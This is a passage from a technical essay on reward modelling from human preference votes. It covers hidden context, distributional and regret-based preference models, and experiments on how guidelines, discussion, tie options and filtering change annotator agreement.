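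The paper's remedies require information about annotators. A developer who knows that the same person cast two votes can estimate how much score gaps vary between people and make an approximate correction. With votes from every group on every comparison, a developer can recover the average score exactly by using only the unanimous comparisons. For two groups with score gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$, the odds that both choose the first response rather than both choosing the second are $e^{g_1+g_2}$, which depends only on the average gap. The paper proves that, with more than three groups, any method of this kind that trains the language model directly must discard the comparisons on which groups disagree.

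### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context without knowing who voted. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted vote share is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

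where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large $s$. The explained-variance measure

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves. The remainder is supposed to be the effect of hidden context.

They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The prompts in that data reveal whether responses were judged on helpfulness or harmlessness, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half by the other criterion. The measure was 0.89 for helpfulness votes, 0.77 for harmlessness votes and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to ten possible scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively.

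Mixed criteria should produce a drop like the one in the combined data, but a low value alone does not show that the unexplained votes have a structure. The researchers' definition of hidden context includes random errors of judgement. Suppose the responses' mean scores have a variance of 1. If every annotator makes a fresh error with a variance of 0.9 in judging each response, $r^2$ is 0.53, and single anonymous votes look the same, with the same $r^2$, if nobody makes errors but stable tastes spread each response's scores by that amount. The difference between 0.89 and 0.77 could likewise mean only that harmfulness is harder to judge.

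Another problem is that $r^2$ depends partly on something the votes can't determine. Annotators only compare responses that share a prompt, so adding 5 to every score on one prompt changes no prediction, but it does change the variance of $\mu$ across the dataset and therefore $r^2$. This makes $r^2$ more convincing as a comparison between similar datasets, with reward models trained the same way, than as an absolute figure.

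The researchers' safety test gives better evidence that the spread had a pattern. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The version with ten possible scores ranked the harmful response above the safe one in 32.1 percent of pairs. When they scored each response by the low end of its distribution instead, the rate fell to 13.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. If every response had the same spread, this change would have lowered all scores equally and left the rankings the same. The spread was evidently larger for many harmful responses, which would be expected if the helpfulness votes favored those responses and the harmlessness votes favored the safe ones. But random errors could also vary between responses, so this result is not proof of a pattern.

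### Anchoring the variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise votes can't fix the size of the estimated spread. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all predictions unchanged. Their solution is to add two labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the probabilities of exceeding them correspond to normal scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, then

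$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + s\,z_1.$$

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that 84 percent of people place above the lower threshold and 50 percent place above the higher one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If 98 percent place it above the lower threshold and 50 percent still place it above the higher one, the mean is still about 1, but the standard deviation falls to about 1.

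In the experiments, the extra labels came from other AI models. For a three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, using these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7 percent for an ordinary reward model to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. Estimating a variance without them gave 73.2 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from the other models' knowledge of which responses were good.

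These experiments provide little evidence about human disagreement. Each label recorded whether another model's score for the response passed a threshold, so the estimated spread may reflect how hard that score was to predict. Labels from many people would be more informative, but they would still mix lasting tastes with momentary errors unless each person judged the same responses more than once.

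### Doing without a single score

A model can represent cycles if it compares the two responses directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes general preference models, which give each response a list of numbers and use those lists to compute a preference for each pair. In the three-group example, such a model can place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle and set the log-odds of one response over another to 0.8 times the sine of the angle between them. All three vote shares are then 67 percent, which matches the example. Comparing such a model with a Bradley–Terry model on held-out votes directly tests whether the single score loses information.

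The third step of RLHF would then need a different goal, because there is no score to maximise. One possibility is to look for a mixture of responses that no alternative beats. In the three-group example, a language model that gives each response a third of the time wins half the votes against any of them. Training on equal scores would leave the model's starting mixture unchanged, so the model would end with this mixture only if it started with it. If it started by giving A 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each, 62 percent of votes would still favour C over its answers after training.

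*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that an optimal policy can exist even when no reward function expresses the preferences. In one example, any chance of a particular disaster is worse than no chance, whatever the other benefits. No average of finite rewards can express this, because a large enough benefit would outweigh a small enough risk. These preferences are still consistent, so the example doesn't show what to do when preferences form a cycle.

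### Judging the decision or the outcome

The formula may also be based on a wrong assumption about what people are evaluating. The standard model assumes that annotators comparing short clips of a robot prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead respond to regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available.

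Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches an exit. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the exit, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. Each step in the second leaves the robot 2 points worse off than the best step would, because it loses 1 point for the step and another for undoing it later. The second clip's total regret is therefore 4, and the logistic formula predicts that the first clip will get 98 percent of votes.

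The regret model predicted human preferences better than the standard model. Knox and colleagues also prove that their method identifies the best behaviour given unlimited votes generated by regret, while the standard model has no such guarantee for votes that follow its own assumptions. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people vote by regret and the developer treats the result as an ordinary reward.

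For a single chatbot reply with one overall score, the two models make the same predictions. A reply's regret is the best possible score minus its own, and the best possible score cancels when annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. The difference matters when a model adds up scores over several steps, as it might for an AI agent that browses the web. An annotator may then prefer a sensible first move that has achieved nothing yet, and a model that counts only results so far would treat that preference as an error.

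### Separating values from biases

Even a model that predicts every vote share correctly may not reveal what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a person's values and a "planner", the process that turns values into choices, including any biases. They prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two, because for any set of values some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour.

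Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 70 percent of the time. They may value length, or they may value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. They may even want short answers and tend to choose the opposite of what they want. The last explanation is absurd, but votes can't exclude it, because reversing the sign of the rationality coefficient $\beta$ and of every score leaves all the predictions unchanged.

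Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. Two examples are that people are perfectly rational and value doing exactly what they did, and that they are perfectly irrational and value the opposite. A realistic account of human values and biases is likely to be more complicated than both.

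The theorem does not undermine the tests for misspecification. All these explanations imply the same vote shares, so a developer can still check whether a reward model reproduces those shares. But the votes can't show whether the developer should want a language model to act on them, which is the gap between votes and goal described at the start.

Developers also don't have to rely on behaviour alone. A developer can assume that people choose better when they know which claims are false, and then test whether annotators still prefer a longer answer after learning that it contains a mistake. If they don't, the developer has a reason to treat the original votes as biased. The developer can't prove this assumption from the votes, but few people would dispute it, and an assumption of this kind is enough to rule out the absurd explanations. More contested cases are harder. If annotators prefer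 a friendly answer to an equally accurate blunt one, there may be no agreed fact that would show whether they value friendliness or are distracted by it.

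## Does disagreement shrink when the annotation task is improved?

Disagreement often shrinks when the task improves. In one experiment, detailed rules raised agreement from 74 to 94 percent. If people disagree less about the same comparisons under better conditions, part of the original disagreement came from the conditions and was reducible. But agreement can also rise because the new task asks a different question, or because someone has removed the contested comparisons.

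### A fresh reward model for each version of the task

Suppose one response in every comparison contains a wrong date. Forty percent of annotators notice the error and vote for the correct response, and the rest split evenly, so the correct response gets 70 percent of the votes. The developer then shows a second group of annotators a fact-check next to each response. In this group, 90 percent notice the error, and the correct response gets 95 percent of the votes. The developer trains a new reward model on each set of votes.

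| Task | Human agreement | Accuracy if the model recognises wrong dates | Accuracy if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 70% | 50% |
| With a fact-check | 90.5% | 95% | 50% |

In the ordinary task, the model that can't recognise wrong dates is 8 points below human agreement, a gap that could easily be mistaken for noise in the votes. With the fact-check, the gap grows to 40 points, because the improved task removes the noise that made the misspecification hard to see. If the new model's accuracy had risen along with agreement, the old errors would mostly have been in the votes.

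The second model has to be trained on the new votes, because a model trained on the old ones has learned to predict answers to the old question. Testing each model on both sets of votes can also help show whether the two versions of the task measure different things. They probably do if each model predicts votes from its own version much better than votes from the other.

The test is fair only if annotators are randomly assigned to a version and both groups judge the same comparisons under the same rules for ties and exclusions. Each annotator should see only one version, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on AI-suggested labels, because someone who has read the detailed rules can't forget them when returning to the short ones. If each group casts two votes on each of 500 comparisons, the difference in agreement has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so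 the experiment would usually detect a rise of 8 or 9 points but often miss one of 4. The standard error is larger if a few people cast most of the votes.

### Detailed rules

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, though on single posts instead of pairs of responses. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two annotators.

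| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The formal question and short definition made no difference in the middle group. Its members disagreed about much the same posts as the first group, so they were probably still applying their own views.

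The result also limits how much of the first group's disagreement carelessness could explain. Annotators with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7 percent of the time, so they could have flipped at most about 3 percent of their labels at random. Random errors at that rate would make two people differ on about 6 percent of posts, but the first group differed on 26 percent. Unless the guidelines also made people more careful, most of the first group's disagreement was about what counts as hateful.

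The first and third groups were answering different questions, so the third group's higher agreement doesn't mean that the guidelines corrected errors in the first group's labels. By the formula from the section on accuracy ceilings, no predictor without information about the annotator could match more than about 85 percent of the first group's labels, while the ceiling for the third group is at least 93.7 percent. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive, because it surveys what people believe, and the third prescriptive, because it asks people to apply one belief that the guidelines spell out. Disagreement is a finding about people's beliefs under the descriptive approach, but under the prescriptive approach it is a sign that the guidelines are unclear or that someone has misapplied them.

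Many annotation guidelines could probably be improved. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis that found at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an uncovered edge case, in 77 percent of the human-evaluation guidelines it examined from major language-technology venues. More detail doesn't always help, though. When *CQA-Eval* (2025) tested an AI judge on medical answers, finer instructions could bring it closer to experts on correctness, but coarser ones worked better for relevance. Human annotators may respond differently, but it seems plausible that rules are easier to write for facts than for relevance.

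*Skywork-Reward-V2* takes written rules furthest, with a separate guideline for each comparison. A language model drafts the guideline, along with a list of the qualities a good response should have and a note on how objective and how controversial the choice is. Human annotators then check and edit these notes and make the final judgement. They must use a search engine for fact-checking tasks and have a language model run the code for programming tasks. The paper reports that removing parts of the method confirmed the importance of this protocol, but it measured the reward model's performance, not agreement between annotators.

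A guideline for each comparison can also produce agreement by leading annotators to a particular answer. The language model that drafts the guideline is shown which response won the earlier vote, so it may write criteria that favour that response. Annotators who follow them would repeat the old vote, including any mistake in it. A developer could test for this by withholding the earlier vote from the model for a random half of the comparisons.

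### Discussion between annotators

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), online workers discussed texts they had labelled differently. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Some workers dropped out, leaving 206 groups split two against one and 102 split one against one.

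Groups were less likely to reach agreement if members blamed the disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence in the text or personal taste. They were no less likely to agree about sarcasm than about places, although people had disagreed more about sarcasm at first. So a high rate of initial disagreement was a poor guide to whether discussion could resolve it.

The researchers knew the right answer for 25 of the sentences about places. They randomly assigned some workers to reconsider their labels without discussion, either with or without seeing how others had voted. Neither of these groups improved detectably, but workers who had discussed the sentences became significantly more accurate. The improvement seems to have come from hearing other people's reasons rather than from taking a second look. However, the two groups without discussion had only 26 and 24 workers, so a small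 benefit from a second look could have gone unnoticed. The accuracy measure also left out answers of "irresolvable", so anyone who used that option on the hardest cases would get a higher score.

Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than it looks, because group members may give in to one another. Workers in this study also had a financial reason to agree, since they expected a bonus if everyone in the group chose the right answer. Schaekermann and colleagues argue that conformity doesn't explain the agreement, because groups split two against one adopted the majority's label only about half the time. But the other half includes groups that stayed divided as well as groups that moved to the dissenter's view, so most of the groups that reached agreement may still have chosen the majority's label.

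A better check is to compare the answers of people from different groups that discussed the same case. If the choice is arbitrary and each group settles it arbitrarily, members of the same group will agree 100 percent of the time, but members of different groups will agree only 50 percent of the time. If there is a good argument to find, separate groups should tend to find it. The 95 percent agreement that Stiennon and colleagues' researchers reached after discussing comparisons of summaries has the same weakness. It also can't be used in the formula for the accuracy ceiling, which requires independent votes.

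### Training people to choose as the model assumes

A developer can try to change how people vote instead of changing the reward model's formula to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the two formulas from the previous section, total reward and regret. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then compared pairs of short routes. Each was randomly assigned to get help with one of the formulas or no help. The table shows the percentage of votes that each formula predicted correctly.

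| Change to the task | Formula | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the formula's value for each route | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people to use the formula | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
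| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The question "Which path do you prefer?" was reworded as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The untrained group in the training experiment shows how misspecification can look like noise. Total reward predicted 53.7 percent of the group's votes, so a developer who assumed that people voted by total reward might conclude that they were choosing almost at random. Regret predicted 68.8 percent of the same votes.

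In every experiment except the first, each group had only nine or ten people, who each cast about 50 votes. The significance tests treat those votes as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The largest effects are still convincing, but the effect of rewording the question could come largely from one or two participants. In another experiment, with a game that involved chance, a question meant to favour a third formula shifted votes significantly towards regret instead. Developers therefore can't assume that people will read a reworded question as intended.

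Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned a new reward function from each set of votes and tested whether it led to near-optimal driving under the game's true scoring rules. Chatbot developers lack such an outside standard. Votes that fit the formula better didn't always produce a better reward function. Training people to use total reward made their votes much more predictable, but the reward functions learned from those votes did poorly, at least partly because the dataset lacked comparisons in which one route ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results. When people were trained to use regret and then given a new game, their votes were no more predictable, but the learned reward functions did better.

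People may also follow a rule without believing in it. After the experiment with the new game, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed that the route the formula scored higher was better. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average answer was 4.8 for total reward and 6.6 for regret, although votes conformed more closely to total reward (86 percent) than to regret (73 percent). If the aim is to learn what people want, the regret votes may be more useful despite their lower conformity, because participants agreed with that rule more often.

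### Ties and strength of preference

A tie option can change measured agreement without changing anyone's opinion, as an earlier example showed. The three students who judged pairs for Jin and colleagues could declare ties, and their agreement was high. But no other group judged the same pairs without a tie option, so the high agreement doesn't show that the option helped.

Some developers deliberately leave out the option of a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made annotators say whether one response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, to discourage noncommittal answers and make them look harder for differences. The same annotators had rated each response separately for helpfulness. In 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal ratings, the combined votes still favoured one response. Some of these preferences must be due to chance,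 because three annotators choosing at random between the two "slightly better" options would be unanimous 25 percent of the time.

An experiment could show whether forced choices reveal real preferences. A random half of the annotators would have a tie option, and the other half would have to choose. The test is how the second half voted on the comparisons that most of the first half called ties. If pairs of annotators in the second half agree 50 percent of the time on these comparisons, they were guessing, and the tie option removes noise. If they agree 58 percent of the time, the votes could be splitting about 70–30, and the tie option would hide a real preference.

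### Filtering

In the same dataset, filtering raised agreement without anyone changing a vote. Annotators voted on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, and weighted kappa for the raw votes was 0.489. The two-point filter described earlier for HelpSteer3-Preference removed 10 percent of comparisons and raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping comparisons whose average rounded to zero then raised it to 0.878.

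We can learn little from the later figures, as the last column shows. It gives the kappa that three annotators would get if they picked one of the six options at random and then applied the same filters. This kappa uses squared distances on the scale.

| Votes included | Reported kappa | Kappa for random votes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.489 | 0 |
| Votes within two points of each other | 0.843 | 0.83 |
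| Also without averages near zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The real votes were clearly not random, because the first filter would have removed 72 percent of random comparisons. But only the raw kappa and the share of comparisons removed show this, so a developer who reports agreement after filtering should also report both.

Filtering can also mislead people who analyse the data later. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences are more reliable, using the votes published with HelpSteer3-Preference. When all but one of the annotators favoured the same response, the remaining annotator agreed 96.35 percent of the time if the others' preference was weak and 100 percent if it was medium or strong.

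However, Wang and colleagues had already applied the two-point filter to those votes. If two annotators vote 2 and 3 and a third favours the other response, the third vote must be −1 or lower, so the filter removes the comparison. The filter can keep an opposing vote only if both other annotators voted "slightly better". Even random votes would give 90, 100 and 100 percent after this filter. Strong preferences may well be more reliable, but testing that requires the unfiltered votes.

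Other projects improved their instructions and filtered their data at the same time. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during data collection and to 0.791 after a final filter. The changes included clearer rules for edge cases, but also keeping only the three closest of up to five ratings and removing annotators who often disagreed with others. In the end, the researchers and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. Without a randomised comparison, we can't tell how much the clearer rules contributed. When Zhang and colleagues restored the contested comparisons, they measured a kappa of 0.389, but this was for the difference between two responses' scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

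Filtering may still be a good way to prepare training data. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, while one trained from the same base model on its predecessor, HelpSteer, scored 66.1 percent. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, but its prompts and responses also differed from HelpSteer2's, so the gain can't be attributed to filtering alone.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

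Survey and test designers distinguish reliability (whether a measurement gives consistent results) from validity (whether it measures the right thing). Kraus and Kroll retell a case in which UCLA researchers wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The annotators agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

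The same thing can happen with chatbot responses. Suppose that under loose instructions 60 percent of votes go to the factually correct response, which is the more detailed of the two in half of the pairs. New instructions tell annotators to prefer detail, and 90 percent of votes now go to the more detailed response. Agreement rises from 52 to 82 percent, while the share of votes for the correct response falls from 60 to 50 percent. A reward model trained on the new votes would also predict them more accurately.

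The developer can detect this problem by mixing in comparisons where one response has a known error, without telling annotators which ones they are, and seeing whether the new instructions increase the share of votes for the correct response. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested AI judges of how well AI agents protect privacy. When the judges saw human annotations from the same scenario, they agreed more with one another and also came closer to labels that the researchers had carefully checked. The greater agreement is encouraging because the judges also came closer to these labels, although the labels are still the researchers' own judgements. The main limit of checks with known errors is that instructions that help people spot false dates may not improve their judgement of tone.

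For qualities that nobody can look up, later user satisfaction might serve as the standard. The developer would take the comparisons where the two versions of the task produced different winners, show each new user one of the two responses at random, and ask some days later whether it had solved their problem. If users do better with the responses favoured under the new instructions, those instructions have improved the annotators' judgments as well as their agreement. Satisfaction is an imperfect standard, since people may be pleased with flattery or with an answer they never discovered was wrong.

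Experts can sometimes judge what users can't. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had clinically trained raters assess emotional support from AI. Two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on how well responses soothed the user and 0.69 on how well they helped the user see the situation differently. The confidence interval for the second kappa ran from 0.39 to 0.85, so those expert ratings could serve as a standard for confirming a large improvement in the annotation task, but they are too uncertain to confirm a small one.

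If there is no outside standard, an experiment can still show which votes depend on the instructions. The developer writes two defensible sets of rules and gives each to a random half of the annotators. If agreement is above 90 percent within each half but the halves choose different winners on a fifth of the comparisons, the rules decided those comparisons, and the developer has to choose between the two sets on other grounds. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item. When two annotators vote differently and cite the same guideline, its wording may be unclear or one of them may have made a mistake. When they cite different guidelines, the guidelines conflict, and more careful annotation won't settle which should take priority.
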